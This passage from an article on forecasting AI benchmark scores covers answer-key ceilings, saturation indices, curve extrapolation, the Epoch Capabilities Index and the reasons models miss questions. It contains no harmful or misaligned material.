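Wrong keys give a cleaner test for contamination when the questions have no answer options. HLE's original key for one case of complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, located the damage in the reticular formation instead of the midbrain. A model with good medical knowledge will answer midbrain and be marked wrong. If a model reproduces several wrong keys this odd, it has probably been exposed to them.

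Leaked answers usually still count toward the score, so a forecast of the record should give scores above C a small probability, and a larger one if *r* comes from an unreliable audit.

### Human experts

The human expert score that comes with many benchmarks can be well below the highest score a model can reach. On GPQA Diamond, the best model now scores 31 points above the PhD-level experts. Models have also passed the expert score on MMLU, though using it as the ceiling would have caused a smaller error.

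These scores are low partly because the test covers more subjects than any one person knows well. Even in their own field, people make mistakes, run out of time or lose interest, and these errors lower the average. The score also depends on whom the researchers recruited. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) adds that human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and that a test can still distinguish between models after they all exceed the human score.

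A human score can also overestimate the ceiling. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that experts get around 90% on HLE questions in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with the error rate above. If the ceiling is about 80%, an expert who answered every question correctly would score about 80%. Experts would score higher only if the answer keys in their field had unusually few errors or if they made the same mistakes as the question writers. A forecaster who took 90% as HLE's ceiling would overstate the headroom by 6 to 18 points.

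### Sampling error

Close to the ceiling, the gaps between models can be smaller than the noise in their scores. For a score *s* on *n* questions, the standard error is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n).

For a score of 96.3% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the standard error is 1.3 points, or between two and three questions. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 94% to 99%. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, one point behind GPT-6 Astra, and that difference could easily be luck.

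The formula treats the questions as a random draw from a larger pool, which is appropriate for estimating how good a model is at graduate-level science. A forecaster of the published score faces less noise, because the 198 questions will be the same next year and only the model's answers can vary from run to run. The noise from repeated runs can't exceed the standard error above and is usually well below it, since a model answers most questions the same way every time. Testers can measure this noise by repeating the exam. But the record is the highest of many scores, so it usually includes some good luck.

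Large benchmarks have much smaller standard errors if their questions are treated as independent. On that assumption, a score of 90% on MMLU's 14,042 test questions has a standard error of 0.25 points. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, object to the assumption because people wrote the questions in blocks by subject, and questions within a block share sources and style. They put the effective sample size closer to 57, the number of subjects, which gives a standard error of 4 points. The larger figure is more appropriate for generalising to subjects that MMLU leaves out, but it makes no difference to a forecast of the MMLU score itself.

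A high score also limits how many bad questions a benchmark can have. GPT-6 Astra missed about seven of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Even if the answer key was wrong on every question it missed, the highest possible score can't be much below 96%, unless the model was lucky or had seen the answers.

### Saturation and stagnation

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues use an index of how hard the leading models are to tell apart, which they calculate as follows:

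1. Take the scores of the top five models, from s₁ (the best) to s₅.
2. Replace the number of questions, n, with an effective number, √n. Some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and their tiny standard errors would otherwise dominate the results.
3. Find the standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n].
4. Divide the gap by that error: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
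5. Calculate the index: S = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the top scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation, and values of 0.9 or more as very high.

For example, the top three entries on GPQA Diamond, used here in place of five, score from 95.3% to 96.3%, although the top two are the same model at different effort settings. The effective number of questions is √198, or about 14, so the standard error is 7.6 points, R is about 0.13 and the index is 0.98, which is very high.

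Step 2 has a large effect. Suppose the best model scores 92% on MMLU and the fifth-best scores 90%. The index treats the test as if it had 118 questions and comes out at 0.75, which counts as high saturation. With all 14,042 questions, the same two-point gap is almost six standard errors and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions across their benchmarks, the ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category.

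Their best-known result is that 29 of 60 text benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The ranking is more trustworthy than this count, which depends heavily on the square root in step 2.

The study also found that older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the trend wasn't statistically significant. Saturation was high or above for 55% of benchmarks over five years old, compared with 43% of those released in the past two years. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, which partly follows from the formula. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Forty of the 60 had documented quality problems, including wrong answers, ambiguity and contamination, so a forecaster who picks a benchmark at random should expect a ceiling below 100%.

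The index can't measure that ceiling because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in. Akhtar and colleagues therefore distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models have similar scores but may be far from the ceiling. Stagnation can end as soon as someone finds a better method. If the top five models had scored between 6% and 8% on HLE in early 2025, the index would have been 0.86, which counts as high. The highest HLE score has since risen by more than 45 points.

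It is easy to mistake one for the other. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index by type of task and found some question-answering tests, including Natural Questions and QuAC, where the top models were bunched well below a perfect score. Majumdar's explanation is that the questions are ambiguous. If the answer depends on something the question leaves out, no model can reliably supply it, however large it is. Majumdar measures this with

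R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before reading the question, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the question removes. If R* is below 1, some uncertainty remains even for a perfect reader. Retrieval can help when the missing information exists somewhere, but not when the "correct" answer is a matter of taste.

Ambiguous questions could plausibly explain a low plateau, but bunched scores alone don't prove it. The leading models may share a weakness, or developers may have stopped running the test, leaving old models at the top of the leaderboard. Showing that a plateau is the ceiling requires reading the questions, as the reviewers of MMLU and HLE did.

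Even real saturation doesn't mean that models have mastered the material, since they can also earn points by ruling out wrong options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) made elimination harder by grouping several questions and pooling their options into one list, without changing the questions or correct answers. With little or no time to reason, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 88.7% to 81.2% on GPQA questions, but only from 89.8% to 88.6% on MMLU-Pro. Pooling can give an old benchmark new room for improvement, but a score on the pooled version won't count in a forecast about the original.

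Epoch AI's head of benchmarking, Greg Burnham, dates GPQA's saturation to winter 2025 and argues that even a saturated benchmark is informative. Artificial Analysis (2026) nevertheless dropped GPQA Diamond from its index that September because models had saturated it. It still publishes GPQA scores on a separate page, but a forecasting question about next year's record score now depends on whether it continues to publish them.

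## Projecting the trend in scores

The quickest way to forecast a benchmark score is to extend the trend in past scores, ignoring what caused the gains. The forecaster plots the best scores against time or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), fits a curve and reads off its value at the target date. The choice of curve matters little for short extrapolations in the middle of the score range, but it matters a lot near the maximum score.

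### Three curves

The best MMLU score rose from 67.5% to GPT-4's 86.4% in the year to mid-2023. Suppose a forecaster had then expected the same progress over the following year.

Measured in points, the same progress would add another 18.9 and take the score from 86.4% to 105.3%, which is impossible. Points per month are a reasonable unit for forecasting a few months ahead from a mid-range score, but a bad one for longer forecasts.

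A forecast made in odds stays below 100%. At 67.5% the best model gave 2.08 right answers for every wrong one, and at 86.4% it gave 6.35, so the odds grew by a factor of 3.06. If they grow by that factor again, the model will give 19.4 right answers for every wrong one, a score of 95.1%. Forecasters usually take the logarithm of the odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the score as a fraction, because equal ratios then become equal steps. Here the log-odds go from 0.73 to 1.85 to 2.97.

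But 95.1% may still be too high. Given the errors in its answer key, MMLU's ceiling is probably somewhere between 93.5% and 95.9%, and the log-odds method takes no account of that. An S-curve with a floor and a ceiling does:

y = g + (C − g)/(1 + exp(−(a + bx))).

Here y is the score, g is the floor (what blind guessing earns), C is the ceiling, and x is time or the logarithm of compute. The number b sets how steep the curve is, and a shifts it left or right. With g = 0 and C = 1 the formula reduces to the log-odds method. It can also be turned round into

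ln((y − g)/(C − y)) = a + bx,

so a forecaster can transform the past scores, fit a straight line, extend it and transform back. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95.1%, the two MMLU scores become 0.43 and 1.95. One more equal step leads to 3.48, which converts back to 93.0%.

| Method | Forecast after one more such year |
|---|---|
| Points | 105.3% |
| Log-odds | 95.1% |
| S-curve, floor 25%, ceiling 95.9% | 93.4% |
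| S-curve, floor 25%, ceiling 95.1% | 93.0% |
| S-curve, floor 25%, ceiling 93.5% | 92.0% |

The S-curve lowers the expected gain from 8.7 points to between 5.6 and 7.0. Changing the ceiling, C, by 2.4 points changes the forecast by 1.4 points, so an error in the ceiling causes a smaller error in the forecast.

It's usually better to set g and C in advance than to estimate them as part of the fit. The floor, g, depends on the question format. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) fixes it at 0.25 for MMLU and at 0 for open-ended questions. The ceiling, C, should come from an audit of the answer key, because scores from the lower half of the curve contain almost no information about where it flattens out.

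### Back-tests

Researchers test how well such curves predict by fitting them without the newest or largest models, then comparing the forecasts with those models' actual scores. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) did this for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute.

Raw compute is a slightly misleading input because developers divide it differently between model size and training data. Epoch AI therefore used known formulas to estimate each model's loss (how badly it predicts text) from its size and data. It then replaced the model's actual compute with the smallest amount of compute that could have achieved the same loss.

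An S-curve predicted aggregate scores across a tenfold increase in compute with a mean absolute error of 6 percentage points, and the error grew with the distance extrapolated. An error of 6 points is tolerable on HLE, which probably has 17 to 30 points of headroom, but it is about as large as the entire gain in the MMLU example.

Longer forecasts had wide ranges. For BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, Epoch AI's extrapolation passed the human level of 80% at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimated about a 90% chance of reaching that level by 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is about eight times as much compute.

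Single tasks were harder to predict than aggregates. Epoch AI predicted more than half of them with an error below 10%, but some forecasts had much larger errors, especially on multiple-choice tasks. Models sometimes learn a task abruptly, and the jump can't be predicted from a curve fitted to earlier scores. Many of these jumps don't show in an aggregate score because they happen at different times. A forecast of the overall MMLU score, which covers 57 subjects, should therefore be more accurate than a forecast for virology alone.

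Low starting scores also lead to bad forecasts, because the start of an S-curve is so flat that tiny differences in score determine its apparent slope. Suppose the best score on a new benchmark rises from 2% to 3%. Five more steps of the same size in log-odds would bring it to 20%. If the second score had been 2.5%, five more of those smaller steps would bring it to 7%. On HLE, that half-point difference is about a dozen questions, which could easily be luck.

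The resulting error may predictably lead forecasters to expect progress later than it comes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet and most of the data come from the flat part of the curve.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used checkpoints of the small open Pythia models to predict how the one trained with the most compute would score on two mathematics tests. The forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. The models were weak and each test had only 128 problems, so the factor of 100 is a rough guide for today's knowledge benchmarks.

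### The best score for a given amount of compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang and colleagues estimated how high a score developers can get from a given amount of pretraining compute after post-training. This is closer to what someone forecasting record scores needs than an average trend is. They used about 5,000 existing results for open-weight models, mostly from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, and tested 2,400 more models themselves.

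For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve against the logarithm of compute to estimate the 98th percentile, the score that 98% of models with that much compute stay below. The fit penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below it, which pulls the curve to the top edge of the data rather than through the middle, where an ordinary fit would run.

They could have fitted the maximum score instead, but the maximum rises just because more people try, and a single odd model can determine it. One model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next-best model built on the same small base scored 8%. Not fitting the maximum is a drawback when forecasting a record, because an eligible outlier would count.

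Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the curves hold for later models. They sorted the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and tested it on models from the next. They measured coverage error, which is the share of later models below the curve minus the intended 98%. It stayed within two percentage points on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and two reasoning benchmarks. On hard mathematics, more than the intended 2% of later models scored above the earlier curve.

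This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Coverage error is based on how many models fall below the curve, so an error of two points doesn't mean that the scores were within two points. And since at most 100% of the models can be below the curve, a curve that is too high can never have a coverage error of more than two points, even if it is a flat line at a perfect score.

A second measure, the fitting penalty, does increase when the curve is too high. Averaged over six benchmarks, the penalty on later models was 21% lower for the S-curve than for a flat line that ignored compute. Accounting for compute therefore improved the predictions moderately. Zhang and colleagues tested the curve only within the range of compute that the earlier models had covered. Their result supports using the curve for next year's models trained with amounts of compute in that range, but it gives much less support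 for using it on a model trained with more compute than any before it.

The study also found that base models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Better post-training alone could therefore add little to MMLU-Pro scores at a given amount of compute, at least as the leaderboard measures them.

### Checking how the leaderboard scores its tests

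That qualification matters because the fitted scores look low next to published records. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 42.4% on GPQA and 56.3% on MMLU-Pro. Claude Fable 5 scored 94% on GPQA Diamond, according to thezvi.

Part of the gap comes from compute. Training DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model of January 2024 took about 8 × 10²³ operations, so a model trained with 10²⁴ is fairly modest by now. The question sets also differ, since Diamond is a selected subset of GPQA.

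The scoring method probably matters more. Hugging Face documents that its leaderboard gives GPQA questions without worked examples and records "normalized accuracy" over four options. Like the first MMLU tests, this kind of measure compares the probabilities of the answer options. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* calls this log-likelihood scoring. The model doesn't write anything, so it can't reason its way to an answer. But Epoch AI tells models to "think step by step" in its GPQA Diamond prompt. On graduate-level science questions, this could easily add tens of points to the score of a model trained to reason.

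The 42.4% must be a raw score, although the word "normalized" could suggest otherwise. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that, for its rankings, the leaderboard also rescales scores so that random guessing earns zero. A rescaled score of 42.4% would correspond to a raw score of 57%, but in a Hugging Face copy of the results table, raw GPQA scores go up to only 47% and rescaled ones to only 29.4%. After correction for guessing, a raw score of 42.4% means that a model near the top of its compute class knew about 23% of the answers.

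The difference between 42% and 94% doesn't mean that open-weight developers can easily improve by that much. Forecasters can still learn from the curve's shape and from how little it shifted over time. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate curve to Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond results for frontier models and again found that scores rose clearly with compute.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark's scores are useful for projecting a trend only for a short time. HLE scores were too low to extrapolate in early 2025, and GPQA Diamond scores were too close to the ceiling by the end of that year. To get around this, Epoch AI puts many benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it calculates from the results of 264 models on 59 benchmarks.

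The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, here with θ for a model's capability:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(θ − D))).

D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope α determines how fast scores rise around that point. It is steeper when the benchmark's questions are closer in difficulty.

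Epoch AI estimates every θ, D and α together, using models tested on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks. If the same models score 80% on one test and 30% on another, the second must be harder. A newer model tested only on the harder one can then be compared with an older model tested only on the easier one. In practice, a model needs at least four usable scores to get an index value. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

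According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, each score is rescaled before the trend is fitted, so that guessing earns 0 and, where the benchmark's error rate is known, the highest attainable score is 1. For example, reviewers found errors in 43% of the questions in the main part of an early version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, so a raw score of 57% there is rescaled to 1.

To forecast a benchmark score, the forecaster extends the index over time, puts the forecast value into the formula as θ, and converts the result, p, back to the benchmark's scale with y = g + (C − g)p. The slope strongly affects the forecast. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

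Some evidence suggests that forecasting through a general capability measure improves accuracy. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) back-tested six methods on 38 models and the same six leaderboard benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used. Predicting the best scores directly from release dates gave a root-mean-square error of 12.5 points, and predicting them from compute gave 11.9. Using the date to predict a general capability measure, and that measure to predict the benchmark score, reduced the error to 8.2 points. Their measure was related to the ECI but simpler. The comparison rests on few record-setting models, so the ranking of the methods could change with more data. Root-mean-square error also weights large misses more heavily than Epoch AI's 6-point average does.

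### How fast the index is rising

In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the best index value had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. The trend line is fitted to 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. Models without reasoning training had improved by 6 points a year. The trend line reaches about 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model.

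The older line fit its data well but predicted later scores poorly. Extended to June 2026, it reaches about 144, whereas Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5.

For HLE, a forecaster can estimate the slope from two models with known scores. OpenAI's o1 had an index of 142.7 and scored 8.0% on HLE at launch, and Fable 5 had an index of 162.5 and scored 53.3%. With a ceiling of 84% and a floor of zero, their transformed scores are −2.25 and 0.55, so the slope is 0.141 per index point. If the 14-point trend continues, the index will be about 177 on 30 June 2027, the deadline in the earlier sample question. That is 14.5 points above Fable 5, which gives a transformed score of 2.61 and an HLE score of 78%.

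| Models used to find the slope | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 84% | Ceiling 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 78% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 74% | 71% | 67% |

The second row uses Claude Opus 4.8, which has an index of 157.7 and scores about 46%. HLE's selection process pushed down the launch scores, which probably makes the slope in the first row too steep. The models in the second row are so close together that the uncertainty in their index values could change the slope a lot. I would use the range from 67% to 78% and ignore the column without a ceiling. These are forecasts of what models could score, and reporting lag may keep the published record lower.

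Another weakness of the index for knowledge benchmarks is that it treats capability as a single number, although developers can improve some skills faster than others. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding test and lower than predicted on a test that involves images. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the index explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

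Most of the 59 benchmarks test coding, mathematics, reasoning or work with tools, and a handful test mainly knowledge. If the index rises because models get better at programming, SimpleQA scores may not rise with it, so the 14-point trend would probably overstate the gain in recall. The trend is a safer guide to scores on HLE and GPQA, which mix knowledge with reasoning.

### Are benchmark scores predictable at all?

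Some researchers doubt that anyone can forecast benchmark scores from compute. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho make this objection in their 2025 paper, *Scaling laws are unreliable for downstream tasks*. Downstream tasks are the tasks people test models on, as opposed to the text prediction developers train them to do.

Few people dispute that loss on text prediction falls smoothly as compute grows, but predicting benchmark scores from loss is harder. Zhang and colleagues describe the link between the two as weak and noisy, partly because models differ in training data and architecture, and testers use different procedures. In their data, base models trained with more compute sometimes score lower than those trained with less.

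Researchers who defend forecasting mostly accept this and change what they predict or measure. Zhang and colleagues predict the highest scores reached after post-training, which rise with compute much more consistently than the scores of individual base models. Cai and colleagues agree that one curve for all models is inadequate, so they give each family of models its own starting abilities in several skills, which then increase with model size and training data.

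Another reply concerns scores near zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make a benchmark easier by degrees until even weak models earn some points. In one version, they show the model the first part of a worked solution. In another, they show the whole solution with some of its words hidden. They then fit an S-curve in which model scale and the amount of help both count:

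a + b₁ × (log of scale) + b₂ × (amount of help).

This sum replaces a + bx in the earlier formula. Setting the help to zero gives a forecast for the original benchmark.

On grade-school mathematics problems, models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations were enough to predict, within 3 points, the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. A standard curve predicted a score 13 points too low. Across that test, a mathematics competition and part of HLE, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

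The 21-point figure makes ordinary forecasting look worse than it usually is, though. The main comparison left out families in which every model scored above zero, where an ordinary curve has more nonzero scores to fit. The method also needs worked solutions and a series of models that differ only in scale. A developer planning its next model has such a series, but it isn't available to someone forecasting a record that any of six companies might set.

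The objection is strongest for a new benchmark with scores near zero, a single narrow task, or a jump of several factors of ten in compute. It is much weaker for a broad benchmark with mid-range scores and a deadline about a year away. The back-tests suggest typical errors of 6 to 8 points in that case, plus the risk of a break in the trend like the one in 2024.

### Easy gains inside a trend

A trend's slope already includes the effects of past discoveries. The rise in MMLU scores includes the benefits of few-shot prompting and better training data, and the recent rise in the ECI includes those of reasoning training. Extending either line assumes that developers will keep finding improvements about as fast as before, whether or not anyone can name the next one. That assumption was reasonable in 2024, but it led to forecasts that were too low because the next discovery was unusually large.

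A forecaster can learn a little about causes by comparing models of equal compute from different dates, since any improvement must come from something other than compute. The leaderboard's GPQA test never let models write out their reasoning, so it excluded the main discovery of 2024 and early 2025. The stable GPQA curve that Zhang and colleagues found therefore doesn't mean that no method was improving GPQA scores in that period.

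So forecasters also shouldn't add easy gains to a trend. If the trend for HLE implies 15 more points and known methods seem likely to deliver 10, the forecast is still 15, not 25, because the 10 points are probably part of the 15. The other five would have to come from methods that nobody has yet shown to work.

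## Diagnosing why models miss the remaining questions

To work out which gains are easy, a forecaster has to look at the questions that the best model still gets wrong, which make up about 45% of HLE. Each wrong answer lowers the score by the same amount, but some are much harder to fix than others. A model that hit the length limit before finishing its answer needs a higher limit, while a model that never learned the fact may need a new training run. If the answer key is wrong, improving the model won't help.

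### Five causes of a wrong answer

| Cause | Typical sign | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fact never stored | Wrong under every wording, even next to the text that surrounds the fact in its source | More training data or a larger model; web search, if the rules allow it |
| Fact stored but not recalled | Right when the prompt resembles the source text, wrong when the question comes cold | Longer reasoning, better post-training |
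| Reasoning slip | Every fact needed is right when tested separately | Longer reasoning, voting, reinforcement learning |
| Misread question | A good answer to a different question | Clearer prompt, better post-training |
| Faulty key | Specialists reject the official answer | None, because the fault lowers the ceiling |

Some correct or nearly finished answers are also marked wrong during testing. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert re-grading of physics benchmarks, counts these "grader errors" separately. Most occur because automatic graders fail to recognise a correct formula written in an equivalent form. Length limits can matter even more. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by more than fifty percentage points just by allowing longer answers. Forecasters should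 look for these testing faults first because they are the easiest to fix.

Real errors don't always fit one row of the table. For *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic financial and Islamic-law questions, two annotators with financial backgrounds reviewed GPT-5's accounting errors and agreed on a cause for each. The model set the problem up correctly but applied the wrong principle in 39% of cases, confused two related concepts in 31%, and made an arithmetic mistake in 20%. A model that applies the wrong accounting standard may lack the right one, or may have it stored and fail to use it. It's often impossible to tell which from the written answer, so an experiment is needed to distinguish a missing fact from an unrecalled one.

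### Stored facts and recalled facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, ran such an experiment on 13 models from Google and OpenAI. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Its ten questions are:

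- **Two with the source text.** In one, the model receives the article up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the other, the same passage ends with a question about the bassist's name.
- **Four without the source text.** Two wordings ask for the bassist. Two reverse the question and ask which band Paterson formed with the others.
- **Four multiple-choice versions** of the questions without the source text.

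Each model answered every question eight times with thinking (reasoning before the final answer) and eight times without. For each question, the grade is

g = correct answers/(correct answers + incorrect answers),

which leaves out answers that are only partly right or impossible to judge. A model *encodes* a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two questions with the source text, with thinking switched off. It *knows* the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four open questions without the text.

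| Model | Never stored | Stored, not recalled even with thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The few facts missing from each row are ones that the model did not encode but answered correctly with thinking, perhaps by inference.

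Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 98% and 95% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. Larger models encoded far more facts, as the two Gemma rows show, but this also left more encoded facts that they could fail to recall.

Recall was worst where the question differed most from the way the fact had probably appeared in the model's training data. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. GPT-5's recall of encoded facts also fell from 82.9% to 74% when the question was reversed. The reverse questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise the link between the two names even when they couldn't produce the answer.

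Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know directly, and fewer than 20% of those it had not encoded. Models trained to think became more consistently correct, so Calderon and colleagues rejected the explanation that thinking just makes their answers more varied, so that one of the eight happens to be right. Most of the Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, did fit that explanation, because they became more likely to get at least one of the eight right and less likely to get nearly all of them right. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that a prompt alone will produce the same gain as training.

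### Whether better recall is an easy gain

Calderon and colleagues conclude that future improvements may depend less on scale and more on better use of what models have already stored. A forecaster should add fewer points to a benchmark score than this suggests, mainly because the leading models' published scores already include the gains from thinking, which were 15 to 22 points for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The facts still out of reach are the 11% to 12% that these models stored but could not recall even with thinking. The study suggests changes to pretraining and post-training that might recover these facts but tests none of them, so the facts are room for improvement but not yet an easy gain.

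The two definitions also widen the gap between encoding and knowing. A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds on one question out of two, but as knowing it only if it succeeds on four out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the four would count as knowing only 66% of the facts.

An ordinary benchmark has one question per fact, usually in one direction, and GPT-5's recall looks much better when measured that way. It failed on 35% of encoded facts under the full definition, but on only 17% in the original direction and 26% in reverse. Thinking reduced these last two failure rates by 12 and 19 points, to about 5% and 7%. GPT-5 never encoded another 5% of all facts. So with thinking on and one direction tested, missing facts and failed recall account for roughly equal numbers of GPT-5's errors, which weakens the case for recall as the main bottleneck.

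The choice of facts matters even more for specialist exams. Wikipedia's opening paragraphs are among the texts developers are most likely to train on. One HLE question is about the number of tendons attached to a small bone near a hummingbird's tail, which is much less likely to appear in training data. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's early reasoning models gained little, while larger models gained a lot. Both points suggest that on a test of obscure facts, more of the misses will be facts the model never stored.

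### Answers that a model never produces

Models store some facts that they fail to recall even after repeated attempts. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) studied this "hidden knowledge" in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampling 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

One study measured a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. Outside scores use what can be observed without looking inside the model, such as the probability it gives an answer. The inside score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to estimate from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The study counts knowledge as hidden when the inside score ranks answers better than any outside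 score. Measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the outside scores, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

Gemma gave BMW a 76% probability when asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, although that exact answer never appeared in the 1,000 samples. On average across the three models, 9% of all questions were ones where the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer.

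The practical gain was small. When the models built each answer by taking the most probable next piece of text at every step, their average accuracy was 21.2%. Letting the probe choose among 1,000 samples raised it to 23.7%. The probe reached 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer whenever the model had failed to produce it, but that isn't possible on a real test. Outsiders also can't read the activations of closed models. Hidden knowledge suggests that better training could bring out more facts, but it gives forecasters little reason to raise their predicted scores for next year.

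### Repeated attempts and several models

A perfect chooser in the same experiment, one that always picked a correct sample if there was one, would have scored 44.3%. This is pass@1,000. More generally, pass@k is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. Testers usually draw n answers, more than k, and count the c correct ones. For each question they then calculate

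pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 20, pass@5 is 45%. Averaging over the questions gives the benchmark's pass@k.

A model that sometimes solves a problem can probably learn to solve it reliably, so problems solved in some runs but not others are a measure of headroom. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) applied this measure to 290 advanced mathematics problems. GPT-5 solved 29% in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 points and the last added only 1.5, which suggested a limit below 50%. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten problems that no run had solved, and it solved none of them.

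A second upper-bound estimate is the union, the share of problems that at least one of several models has solved. All the runs Epoch AI had collected, from GPT-5 and other models, together solved 57% of the problems, and Epoch AI guessed that even unlimited reruns would solve less than 70%. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group of runs had solved, so the models mostly shared the same weaknesses. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only one that could search the web.

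Such a limit applies to the models tested and can be far too low for their successors. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time will solve it about once in 1,000 attempts, so 132 attempts will probably all fail. A successor that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve it in 35% of attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that whether a ceiling appears can depend on k. In their fits for small models on grade-school mathematics, pass@1 levelled off below a perfect score as compute grew, but the plateau disappeared by about k = 100.

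Unions also depend on luck. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the best of three models scored 96.1% alone. With one answer from each model, the union ranged from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which answers the tester kept. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) shows that success rates alone don't determine a union. If two models each answer a question correctly half the time, at least one of them could be right anywhere from 50% to 100% of the time. The figure is 75% if their answers are independent.

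### Guessing on multiple-choice tests

On a multiple-choice test, pass@k rises quickly with k even if the model guesses at random. The chance that k independent random guesses among n options include the correct answer is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k.

| Attempts | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 44% | 19% |
| 4 | 68% | 34% |
| 10 | 94% | 65% |

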